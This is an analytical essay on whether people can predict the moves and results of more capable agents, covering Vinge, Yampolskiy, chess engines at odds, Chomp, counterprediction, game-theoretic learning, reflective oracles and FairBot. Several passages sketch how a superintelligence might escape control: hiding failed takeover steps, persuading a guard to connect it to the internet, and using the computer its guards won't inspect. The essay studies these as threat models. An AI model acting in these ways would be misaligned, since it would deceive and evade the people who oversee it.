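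The dispute therefore depends partly on how a machine could recover from surprises. Suppose a takeover needs 20 steps, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of success because the world is hard to predict. If a single failure ends the attempt, the plan has about a 12 per cent chance of success (0.9²⁰). If the machine can try each step twice, the chance of success rises to 99 per cent for each step and about 82 per cent for the plan. The machine would get those second tries if it could hide its failures, but might not if its first failure alerted people.

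## Predicting the moves and the results of a more capable agent

If irreducible processes exist, no observer, however clever, has a shortcut for predicting them. Another limit applies only to observers less capable than the agent they want to predict. If a chess player could work out every move a better player would make, they could make those moves themselves, and the other player would no longer be better.

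### From Vinge's fiction to Vinge's principle

Vinge ran into this limit as a young writer. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee that becomes highly intelligent through a link to a computer. He never wrote the sequel he had in mind, about the first human with enhanced intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying something similar, which the editor John Campbell rejected in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can easily describe a character who is richer or stronger than any real person, but to show what a far more intelligent character would think of, the author has to think of it first.

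Authors can get around this a little by spending a month on a plan that their character makes in a minute. That works for what Vinge called "weak superhumanity" in his 1993 essay, a humanlike mind that runs much faster. He thought "strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years.

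Vinge described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Yudkowsky later called this view the *event horizon thesis*. It holds that the results of superintelligence will be alien and unpredictable in a way that the results of earlier technologies were not, so nobody can see past its arrival, just as nobody can see into a black hole. Vinge's principle is much weaker, because it rules out only predicting exactly what a more capable agent will do.

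Vinge himself didn't keep to the event horizon thesis. In the same essay, he predicted that people would fail to confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He didn't say what the advice would be, so he predicted the result of a more capable agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves.

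In September 1998, Hanson collected comments on Vinge's ideas from many invited writers in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and opened a two-week public discussion. Bostrom objected in his comment that the event horizon thesis is a very strong claim, since it says that knowledge about the world after superintelligence is impossible to get, not just scarce. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to prepare for superintelligence in one way rather than another, because nobody could anticipate what difference the choice would make.

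Yampolskiy also quotes predictions by Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he expected economic theory to predict some of what they did. He also thought a superintelligence would be powerful enough to arrange matter as its values required, so someone who knew its creators' values could predict roughly how the world would end up. The prediction about space assumes that the superintelligence has a goal that more resources would serve, and the prediction from values assumes that the creators succeed in giving it the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that they might fail by accident. He also noted that someone who knew a machine would maximise pleasure might still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure.

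The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and he counted an event as predictable if people have a reason to consider some possible futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. By this standard, the event horizon thesis is true only if people have no reason to think any future after superintelligence more likely than any other. Physics already provides such reasons. Nielsen added that computer science does too, because mathematicians have proved that some problems have no fast general method of solution, even for a superintelligence.

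### Yampolskiy's proof

Vinge's principle is usually an informal remark. In 2019 Yampolskiy presented it as a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
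5. So nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

The contradiction arises only if step 1 means that the person can predict *every* decision. The proof therefore shows at most that the person can't predict some decisions. Suppose a superintelligence makes a million decisions a day, and a person correctly predicts all of them except one, which is to build an engine that no human would have thought of. The machine can still be the smarter of the two, so there is no contradiction. The proof doesn't show whether the person will fail to predict one decision in a million or nearly all of them, or whether those decisions will matter.

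Step 2 assumes that whoever can predict a choice could have made it unaided, but people can often predict choices they couldn't have made. If the courier always does what it announces, and it announces that it will take the motorway, a passenger with no sense of direction can predict its route. A developer can predict a program by running a copy of it. Yampolskiy could answer that a developer with a copy can make the same decisions, by doing whatever the copy does. That is true, but the developer and the copy together are as smart as the superintelligence only because the copy is a superintelligence, and step 4 is about people. The proof works best for a person who has to predict the machine by working out what it should do.

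Even then, step 4 doesn't hold in every domain. In noughts and crosses, if one player has two marks in a row and the third square is empty, the other player has to fill that square to avoid losing, unless they can win at once. A child can predict that a superintelligence will follow this rule. The child then makes the same decision as the superintelligence, which isn't a contradiction, because nobody can play such a position better than the child. Arbital allows for this exception. If a domain is extremely simple and sufficiently closed, people may already know the best way to play, which leaves no room for superhuman play.

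Some moves are unpredictable even in a simple domain. All nine opening moves in noughts and crosses lead to a draw if both players then play perfectly, so even a perfect player can't tell which square a superintelligence will choose first. The uncertainty comes from having several equally good options, and would be the same if the opponent were a child. Being as capable as an agent therefore isn't enough to predict its moves, which is why two chess grandmasters of equal strength regularly surprise each other.

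Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by "Bayesian surprise", the difference between observers' beliefs before and after they see what the agent does. As a rule of thumb, he expects surprise to be proportional to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the agent. The rule doesn't always hold. When checkmate in one move is available, a beginner might overlook it and play almost anything, while a world champion will see it. An average player can therefore predict the champion's move more reliably than the beginner's.

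He also concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This would follow if people could establish that a machine was safe only by predicting each of its acts. But an engineer can prove that the courier's speed filter works without knowing where the courier will turn. It might be impossible to find such a proof for everything that could make a superintelligence dangerous, but Vinge's principle doesn't show that it is.

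### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov and couldn't have predicted its moves from their own understanding of chess. Arbital points out that they gave up that ability when they built a machine that played better than they did. But they knew how it chose its moves, so they knew it would try to win. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that this is typical of capable agents, and that an observer can predict the result of their moves more confidently than the moves themselves.

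An observer can predict the result of a game without being able to predict the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, the observer estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue chooses a move at random with those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about the next move for both players, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

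A small example shows that the two expectations are compatible. Suppose an expert in a winning position has to make ten decisions. Each has four options, of which one keeps the win and the other three lose the game. An observer who can't tell the options apart gives each a 25 per cent chance of being the expert's choice. The expert makes all ten decisions correctly and wins every time, while a player who chose at random with these probabilities would do so with a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

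The difference is that only the expert's choice depends on which option is right. The observer gives option A a 25 per cent chance of being right. The expert chooses A exactly when it is right, so the probability that A is right *and* the expert chooses it is also 25 per cent. For the random player, that probability is only 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25 per cent. Adding up the four options gives the expert a 100 per cent chance of keeping the win at each decision and the random player a 25 per cent chance.

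The observer can conclude that C was right if the expert chooses it, but if the random player chooses C, the probability that it was right is still 25 per cent.

Now suppose the observer understands the game a little, and at each decision gives one option a 70 per cent chance of being right and the other three 10 per cent each. If the expert chooses one of the unlikely options, the observer should conclude that the expert has seen something the observer missed. If RandomBlue, which chooses at random using the observer's probabilities, picks one of them, there is a 90 per cent chance that it has given up a winning position. RandomBlue keeps the win at each decision with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, which gives it about one chance in 700 of getting through all ten. An observer who always chose the most likely option would succeed with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about one time in 35. RandomBlue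 is therefore a worse player than the observer, because it sometimes makes moves that the observer would reject.

### What the observer doesn't know

Chess has no hidden information, so an observer with logical omniscience would know which moves keep a win. In the ten-decision game, such an observer would give the right option a probability of 100 per cent each time, and RandomBlue, using those probabilities, would play exactly like the expert. The two players differ only because the actual observer doesn't know everything that follows from the rules. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about Stockfish. An observer surprised by a stronger player's move learns something new about the consequences of rules they already knew.

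Ignorance of ordinary facts can have the same effect. If the right option depended on a card that only the expert could see, the observer's probabilities would be the same as before. A superintelligence would probably have both advantages, because it could know facts that people don't and draw new conclusions from facts that people do know.

Coin tosses show the same pattern without any intelligence, but the forecast has different grounds. No one can predict a single toss of a fair coin, yet anyone can predict, with a probability of about 99.7 per cent, that 10,000 tosses will produce between 4,850 and 5,150 heads. That forecast follows from the probability of heads on each toss and the independence of the tosses. An observer who treated the expert's decisions in the same way would give the expert a one-in-a-million chance of winning. To predict that the expert will win, the observer also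 has to know that the expert chooses moves *because* they lead to a win.

This difference shows up when something interferes. If someone turns the first 1,000 coins to tails, the remaining 9,000 tosses will not produce extra heads to make up for it, but if someone closes the motorway, the courier will take another road and still try to arrive by noon. A thermostat also corrects for interference, so its owner can predict the temperature of a room without knowing when the heating will switch on. The objection is therefore right that unpredictable steps and a predictable result don't prove that something is intelligent. They can occur wherever a system corrects its course towards a target, and intelligence adds the ability to do this in many more situations.

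### A proof that the first player wins

The forecast that Deep Blue will beat an amateur is inductive, but mathematicians can sometimes prove who will win without finding a winning move. The best-known example is Chomp, which David Gale described in 1974. Two players start with a rectangular bar of chocolate whose bottom left square is poisoned. They take turns choosing a square and eating it, along with all remaining squares above it, to its right, or both. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

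If the bar has more than one square, the first player can always win. The game has to end and can't be a draw, so one of the players must have a strategy that wins whatever the other does. Suppose it is the second player. Then the second player must have a winning reply even if the first player begins by eating only the top right-hand square. But choosing any other square on a full bar also removes the top right-hand square, so the first player could have begun with that reply and left the opponent the same chocolate. The first player could then win, which contradicts the assumption. Mathematicians call this argument *strategy stealing*.

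From the proof, we can predict that a perfect player who wants to win will win if it moves first, but we can't predict its moves, even the opening one. For small bars, a computer can find a winning opening move by checking every possibility. Nobody knows a general rule that gives one for every rectangular bar.

The proof also does not guarantee that a superintelligence would win, because it is about a perfect player, and a superintelligence only has to be much better than people. A bar of 1,000 by 1,001 squares has more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible positions, far too many for any machine to check one by one. Unless a superintelligence discovered a pattern that people have missed, it might know that a winning opening existed and still be unable to find it.

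Even a perfect player can lose if it moves second. On a square bar, people know how to win. The first player eats the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves one row and one column that meet at the poison. After that, whenever the opponent eats from the row or the column, the first player eats the same amount from the other. A ten-year-old who moves first and follows these instructions will beat any superintelligence, provided that it obeys the rules. Superior ability supports the forecast "it will win" only if the agent is in a position from which it can win.

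### What supports "it will win" outside games

A game has a short list of legal moves and an agreed definition of winning. Outside games, the forecast that a superintelligence will get what it wants depends on evidence about its goal, ability and starting position.

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, but observers may be wrong about the goal of a trained AI. They will then predict the wrong result even if the AI fully achieves its goal. Arbital suggests that observers might infer a goal when a short description covers the results of an agent's past actions, and then expect similar results in future. This is reasonable, but several goals may fit the same record, as with the courier and its customer ratings. Observers may also recognise what an agent is doing without knowing its goal. In another of Arbital's examples, people who found superconducting cables in an alien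 machine could rely on instrumental convergence to guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for.

A record of success can be powerful evidence of ability. Suppose an observer of the ten-decision game thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a player is an expert, and otherwise expects it to choose at random. After the player wins one game, the probability that it is an expert is about 99.9 per cent, because an expert is a million times more likely to win. But the win is evidence of ability at that game. Similarly, chess engines' long record against human players supports confident forecasts about chess. A superintelligence has no record against humanity, so people have to reason from the records of weaker systems at narrower tasks.

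The effect of the starting position is easier to study because chess players have long played at odds, with the stronger player starting without some pieces.

### Chess without a queen

Removing one of the engine's pieces leaves its goal the same but worsens its position. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) examines games by a version of the engine Leela that its developers trained to play with such handicaps. Because this version trained against a model of human play, it exploits the mistakes that people tend to make. A perfect opponent would almost certainly beat it from these positions, so any forecast that it will win also depends on the opponent's weaknesses.

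Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a contest in which each human had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move. The engine played without a rook and won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, well above that of most club players, and included two international masters, the title just below grandmaster. Another engine checked the moves and put the accuracy of all five human wins at 97 per cent or higher. From these and other results, the project estimated that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to score 50 per cent against the engine when it plays without a rook, and about 2600 when it plays without a knight.

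The standard rating formula turns these estimates into forecasts. A player rated *d* points above the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a draw counts as half a win. Someone rated 2600 should score about 76 per cent against the engine when it plays without a rook and 50 per cent when it plays without a knight. For someone rated 2200, the figures are 24 and 9 per cent. These forecasts are rough because the Jerusalem contest was small and many of the players were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength.

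The time limit affects the forecast as much as the missing piece does. In games with three minutes a player plus two seconds a move, the engine played without a rook against grandmasters ranked among the top 50 in the world. It won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. By the same formula, the player rated 2600 would score only about 14 per cent at this speed, compared with 76 per cent in a slow game. The engine moves quickly in both kinds of game, so the extra time helps only the human.

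A larger handicap doesn't always change the result either. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports on games in which the engine gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. He offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games. When each side had three minutes, the engine scored more than 86 per cent over 300 games, many of them against international masters. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, won the prize after Kaufman allowed an extra second a move. He beat the engine by 20 to 14, though he lost more games than he won on his first day.

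These results probably make the engine look somewhat stronger than it is. Gillen points out that in the data from ordinary online games, people who start to win may stop playing or choose a harder challenge, while those who keep losing carry on. People may also copy the engine's fast pace and so play worse than they would against a human.

If the handicap is large enough, even a beginner can beat the engine. A commenter on Gillen's post, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, lost repeatedly when the engine was missing only its queen, but won after about nine attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. By exchanging pieces, the commenter reached endings in which the engine had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one for danger. Those endings were nearly as simple and closed as noughts and crosses, so the engine's greater skill no longer helped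 it much.

Gillen thinks playing the engine helps correct the common intuition that structural advantages usually outweigh differences in intelligence. The games show that an advantage that looks decisive may not be, but also that some advantages are decisive. A forecaster can't learn from them which kind people would have over a superintelligence. Gillen doesn't think the games settle whether developers could keep a powerful AI confined while it worked for them, because that dispute is mostly about other things, such as whether people could tell an AI's good research from research that only looks good.

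It is also hard to judge a handicap in advance. An earlier post, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, gave the engine a Lichess rating of around 2250 when it exchanged a queen for a knight. In 2026 Kaufman put it at about 2800. Faster games may explain part of the difference, but the developers had also greatly improved the engine. Anyone relying on the earlier estimate would have badly underestimated the engine at the same handicap.

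When a chess engine starts without its queen, both sides can see which pieces are missing, and the engine can get a queen back only by moving a pawn to the far end of the board. A superintelligence on an isolated computer would also start with a handicap, but it might be able to remove that handicap in ways that no rule book lists, for example by persuading one of its guards to connect it to the internet.

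## Predicting agents that respond to the prediction

Some agents respond to forecasts about them, so a forecast that would have been right can turn out wrong because the agent learned of it. A chess engine, by contrast, plays no differently when a spectator predicts that it will win.

Suppose an engineer connects a lamp to a keyboard so that typing "on" switches the lamp off and typing "off" switches it on. Anyone who has to type a forecast of the lamp's next state will be wrong, however well they understand the wiring. If the forecast f is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the lamp's state will be 1 − f. A correct forecast would require f = 1 − f, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls such a machine a counterpredictive device. She asks what would happen if it were presented to the intellect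 Laplace imagined, which knows the position and momentum of every particle in the universe. In a deterministic world, that intellect should be able to predict everything, including the lamp, yet any forecast it typed would be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

A bystander who sees the word "on" on the screen knows that the lamp will go off, and so does the person who typed it. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. This seems right for the lamp. The wiring and the typed word determine what the lamp will do, and the only impossible task is giving the lamp itself a correct forecast.

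### Forecasts that an agent can work out for itself

Keeping the forecast from the lamp solves the problem. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that secrecy doesn't help against an agent that can work out the forecast without being told. His argument has three conditions:

- The agent chooses rationally between at least two options.
- It cares more about proving the forecaster wrong than about any difference between the options.
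- It knows what information the forecaster has, and has time to calculate what follows from that information before it must choose.

Suppose the courier expects a utility of 0.8 from the motorway and 0.7 from the side streets, and gets an extra 0.2 for surprising the forecaster. If the forecast is "motorway", the side streets are worth 0.9 and the courier takes them. If the forecast is "side streets", the motorway is worth 1.0 and the courier takes that. If the forecaster's information implied that the courier would take the motorway, the courier would work this out and take the side streets, making the implied prediction false. True information can't imply a false prediction, so the information must imply no prediction at all. Scriven called such predictions "unmakable" rather than secret, because the forecaster has no prediction to withhold.

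He thought the argument applied to computers too, since a programmer can easily give one the contrary motive. A superintelligence would often meet the third condition, because it could probably repeat any calculation that people had done. Whether it meets the second depends on its goals. Most agents have no interest in proving forecasters wrong, but an agent may temporarily gain such an interest. For example, if guards can inspect only one of two computers, a machine that wants to avoid inspection has a reason to use the one they don't expect.

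The philosophers Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in the argument. The failure shows that a choice is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor can do enough calculation to finish its forecast and the agent can do enough to repeat that forecast and then violate it. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other does. If simulating an opponent takes slightly more calculation than the opponent does, each must do more than the other, so they can't both finish.

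For every predictor or agent, there may be an opponent with enough computing power to defeat it. Scriven needed something stronger, a single agent that escapes every possible predictor. He could suppose that the agent can calculate without limit, but then the predictor could too. Lewis and Richardson point out that two such opponents would calculate forever unless the hidden premise is true after all, and they deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

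Their reply defeats the claim of unpredictability in principle, but it doesn't much help people who want to predict a superintelligence, because if the result depends on who can do more calculation, the superintelligence will usually win. The reply also doesn't apply to the lamp, which does no calculation because someone gives it the forecast.

### Showing a forecast to its subject

A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of announcing a forecast. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagined a scientist who could observe everything in a man's brain and show him a description of its activity. Reading about his own breathing might excite the man and change how fast he breathed, but the scientist could include this effect in the calculation. If a man who reads the forecast "r breaths a minute" then takes 12 + r/4 breaths a minute, the scientist should write 16, because 12 + 16/4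 = 16.

MacKay thought this method must fail for the part of the brain that takes in the description. To allow for the effect in advance, the scientist would have to describe that part as it would be after the man had read and believed the description, and it isn't in that state yet. Whatever the scientist writes will therefore be out of date as soon as the man believes it. MacKay concluded that the description isn't "the truth", because anyone would be right to believe the truth. This goes too far, because a statement can be true even if telling someone would make it false, as with "You haven't heard about your birthday party". MacKay accepted that the description may be valid for the scientist as long as he keeps it to himself.

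A forecast can avoid the paradox if the agent neither receives it nor works it out. Keeping it from the agent takes more than not announcing it, because people reveal their forecasts when they act on them. Scriven gives the example of an insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver infers that the insurer expects another accident, drives more carefully, and proves the insurer wrong. Similarly, developers who add a guard only where they expect a machine to misbehave reveal that expectation to the machine. Scriven advised anyone with secret, useful information about an opponent to save it until using it would bring a very large gain, since using it once may make it useless later.

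### Wolpert's limit on inference devices

David Wolpert derived a more general limit from the fact that a forecaster is part of the world it forecasts. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) defines an *inference device* as anything, such as a weather computer or a person with a telescope, that can be set up to consider a question about the world and then gives a yes-or-no answer. The device can *infer* a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, it can be set up to guarantee a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?"

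Every inference device fails to infer something. For example, no device can correctly answer the question, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" "Yes" is wrong because the device didn't answer "no", and "no" is wrong because it did. Adding a second device to handle such questions doesn't help, because the two together count as a larger device, which can't infer its own answers either.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, also describes a limit on two devices, Alice and Bob. He assumes that how one is set up never restricts how the other can be set up. Suppose Bob must predict whether Alice will answer "yes", and Alice must predict whether Bob will answer something other than "yes". If Bob says "yes" and is right, Alice also says "yes", so she is wrong about Bob. If Bob says "no" and is right, Alice says "no", so she is also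 wrong. They can't both be right, so no two such devices can each be guaranteed to predict the other.

Wolpert's theorems hold under any laws of physics and for devices with unlimited computing power, but they imply less about superintelligence than this generality suggests. The quantity that a device is certain to get wrong is its own answer, which another device may be able to predict. The second theorem implies that people and a superintelligence couldn't each be guaranteed to predict the other, but it doesn't determine which side would fail. Neither theorem prevents a forecaster from being right about acts that are unrelated to the forecaster's answers.

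### When a public forecast can be right

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, and Herbert Simon reached a similar result for elections. Suppose a traffic service announces what share of drivers will take the motorway, and a higher forecast makes more drivers avoid it. If the service announces a share p, the share who actually take the motorway is 0.8 − 0.5p. A forecast of 80 per cent is wrong because only 40 per cent then take it, and a forecast of 40 per cent is wrong because 60 per cent do. The forecast is correct when p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 53 per cent.

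A correct forecast of this kind exists whenever R is *continuous*, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the response. The response always lies between 0 and 1, so the difference R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. Because the difference also changes without jumping, it must be exactly zero for some p, and that p is a correct forecast. Mathematicians call it a fixed point of R.

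Scriven objected that real responses to a forecast can jump. Suppose a candidate would win 55 per cent of the vote if the forecast gave them 50 per cent or less. If it gave them more, some supporters would switch sides, leaving them with 45. A forecast of 55 would then produce 45, and a forecast of 45 would produce 55. Every exact forecast is wrong, because the result drops from 55 to 45 as soon as the forecast passes 50. But a forecast of "between 45 and 55 per cent" is right as long as voters respond to it in one of these two ways.

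The traffic service also needs to know how drivers respond to announcements. Scriven observed that Simon's pollster succeeds only by knowing things the voters don't, such as how they would vote without a forecast and how a forecast would change their votes. A voter rich enough to repeat the research could make the prediction wrong. But if that voter can change only one vote in a million, a forecast with a margin of one percentage point should still be correct.

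There may also be more than one correct forecast. If a bank's customers read that hardly anyone will withdraw their money, hardly anyone does, but if they read that nearly everyone will, they rush to withdraw theirs before the bank runs out. Either forecast could make itself true, so a forecaster who wants only to be accurate has no reason to prefer the harmless one.

The lamp has no fixed point because it can only be on or off, but making its response random can create one. Suppose the forecast is a probability p that the lamp will go on, and the lamp responds by going on with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 0.5 is then correct, but it doesn't help predict what the lamp will do on a particular occasion. An agent that wants to avoid prediction would randomise for this reason. If it chooses among n options with equal probability, a predictor has only a 1/n chance of being right.

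Scriven added that a contrary agent can also falsify probability forecasts. Let p be the forecast probability that the lamp will go on. If the lamp always goes off when p is 0.5 or more and always goes on when p is less, no value of p is correct. But if a fair coin toss decides the outcome when p is exactly 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 is correct, so changing the response at that one value is enough to remove the paradox.

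### Two agents that predict each other

So far, one side has made forecasts and the other has reacted. Now suppose a thief waits for the courier on either the motorway or the side streets. The thief wins if they choose the same route, and the courier wins if they choose different ones. Game theorists call this *matching pennies*, after a version in which two players each show a coin.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers the case where the players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If both could predict perfectly, the thief would go wherever the courier went and the courier would go wherever the thief didn't, but no pair of choices satisfies both. They can't predict each other by simulation either, because the thief's program would run the courier's, which would run the thief's, without end. The paper quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore,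 who says that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing against them.

The usual solution is for each player to choose a road by tossing a fair coin. Neither can then do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. A spectator who knows this still can't predict which road the courier will take tomorrow, but can predict that the thief will catch the courier on about half the days.

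Two agents with the same interests can be easier to predict when they predict each other. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a collision, so if each expects the other to keep to their own left, both keep left. Telling them this forecast makes it more likely to come true.

### Learning to predict a rational opponent

Players who don't know each other's code might learn to predict each other from experience. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who hold beliefs about each other's strategies, update those beliefs correctly, and choose their best reply. They proved that the players will eventually predict each other's play accurately, and their play will approach a Nash equilibrium, if each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. They called this condition a *grain of truth*.

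Beliefs that meet the condition are hard to find when both players are reasoning about each other. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues retell an example that works, from Kalai and Lehrer, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). It uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the players might get 2 each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round and then defect, and to respond to any earlier defection by defecting forever. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's real strategy is among those the other considered possible.

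John Nachbar's papers of 1997 and 2005 show why it is hard to extend this to larger sets of strategies. He considers two players in a repeated game who value later rewards less than earlier ones and choose the best strategy given their beliefs. He proved that in many games, including matching pennies, three conditions can't all hold:

- Each player learns to predict the other whenever both use strategies from the sets they anticipated.
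- These sets are varied enough that, if one contains a strategy, the other contains simple strategies based on it.
- The sets contain the strategies that are best given the players' own beliefs.

Suppose the courier's best strategy is a fixed program that chooses a road each day from the record of earlier days, and that the thief anticipates this program. The second condition requires the courier to anticipate a thief that runs the same program and goes to the same road. The first requires the courier to learn to predict that thief. But a courier that could predict the thief would take the other road, and this thief catches the courier every day. So the program wasn't the best strategy. The same conflict arises for any fixed program.

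Nachbar's theorem still allows learning to succeed in some cases. The prisoner's dilemma example avoids the conflict because its players consider only a narrow range of strategies. An observer may know enough about an opponent to justify a narrow range. With a superintelligence, people would have less reason to think that their range included its actual strategy.

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a related theorem in a paper on the "impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents". The theorem is narrower than that title suggests. Two players repeatedly play a game such as matching pennies, whose only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Before the first round, every payoff shifts by a small random amount, and each player knows only their own payoffs. The players see each other's actions but nothing else, and they always choose exactly the best strategy given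 their predictions. If the shifts are small enough, then almost certainly at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever method of learning they use. That player's predicted probabilities remain substantially wrong in a positive fraction of the rounds.

The theorem depends on the small changes to the payoffs. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same. With slightly irregular payoffs this almost never happens, so at each point the player has a definite best choice. If both players had learned to predict well, each would know roughly what the other was about to do, and in matching pennies at least one of them would then want to do something else. When a player exploits a prediction, that choice also gives the opponent new evidence, and the opponent's response can make the prediction false.

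Foster and Young's conclusion doesn't cover an observer who can read an agent's code or who knows its payoffs. It also depends on perfect rationality. In 2003 they showed that players who test hypotheses about each other, discard those that fail, and choose nearly optimal strategies can be close to equilibrium almost all the time. Slightly less rational opponents can therefore be easier to predict, at least in these games.

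### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the endless simulation by giving both players access to a hypothetical device called a *reflective oracle*. In the theory of computation, an *oracle* answers questions that ordinary programs may be unable to answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can query the same oracle. A program can query whether the probability that program M outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

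This last rule resolves the problem of the contrary lamp. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, and then does the opposite of what the oracle says. If the oracle said "yes" more than half the time, the program would output 1 less than half the time, and the rules would require the oracle to always say "no". Saying "yes" less than half the time leads to the reverse contradiction, so the oracle must say "yes" exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, in which case the rules allow a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows these rules for every program at once.

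When players use a reflective oracle to choose their best acts, they play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the courier and the thief each take the motorway half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. The thief can find out that the courier takes the motorway with probability 0.5, but can't copy the courier's choice, because the oracle answers each question independently. This rules out the thief in Nachbar's argument who goes wherever the courier goes. Every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so in a game with several equilibria the players' behaviour depends on which oracle they have.

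*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses reflective oracles to build a large set of possible environments, including some that contain other agents of the same kind. An agent that considers all of these environments possible has a best policy that it can carry out with the oracle, so each such agent can include the others among the possibilities it considers. Wyeth and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2016 paper, say that it didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Their players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium when they repeat a known game forever.

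Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who start without knowing the rules of the game. These players use *Thompson sampling*, which means they pick one hypothesis at random, giving more likely hypotheses a greater chance, and act for a while as if it were true. As play continues, the probability that each player's strategy is close to the best reply approaches 1.

The oracle avoids the regress, but no ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle. One version is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converge on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. The halting problem is also limit-computable. A program can output "runs forever" for another program and change that output if the other program stops, but nobody can tell in general whether the current output is final.

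The players must also use the same oracle. Opponents who used different approximations might not agree about which equilibrium they were playing, and rivals have no obvious way to settle this beforehand. The results are valuable mainly because they show that agents can hold consistent beliefs about equally powerful agents, but they don't give forecasters a method fast enough to use.

### Programs that prove they will cooperate

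Two programs can predict each other without randomness if each looks for a proof about the other instead of running it. This result depends on Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems such as *Peano arithmetic* (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about what PA itself can prove, and the theorem is that, for any statement P, if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P.

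PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it already proves. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA accepts the implication for every P. If PA could prove the implication for a false statement such as 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove that 0 = 1.

In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues used the theorem to study programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's code. One of their programs, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If two FairBots meet, they must both cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. Call the two FairBots A and B, and let P be the statement "A and B both cooperate".

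1. Suppose PA proves P. Then PA proves that A cooperates and also proves that B cooperates.
2. A cooperates if PA proves that B does, and B cooperates if PA proves that A does. So both cooperate, and P is true.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, since it uses only the two programs' code and simple facts about proofs. PA therefore proves "if PA proves P, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
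5. So PA proves that each program cooperates, and both programs cooperate.

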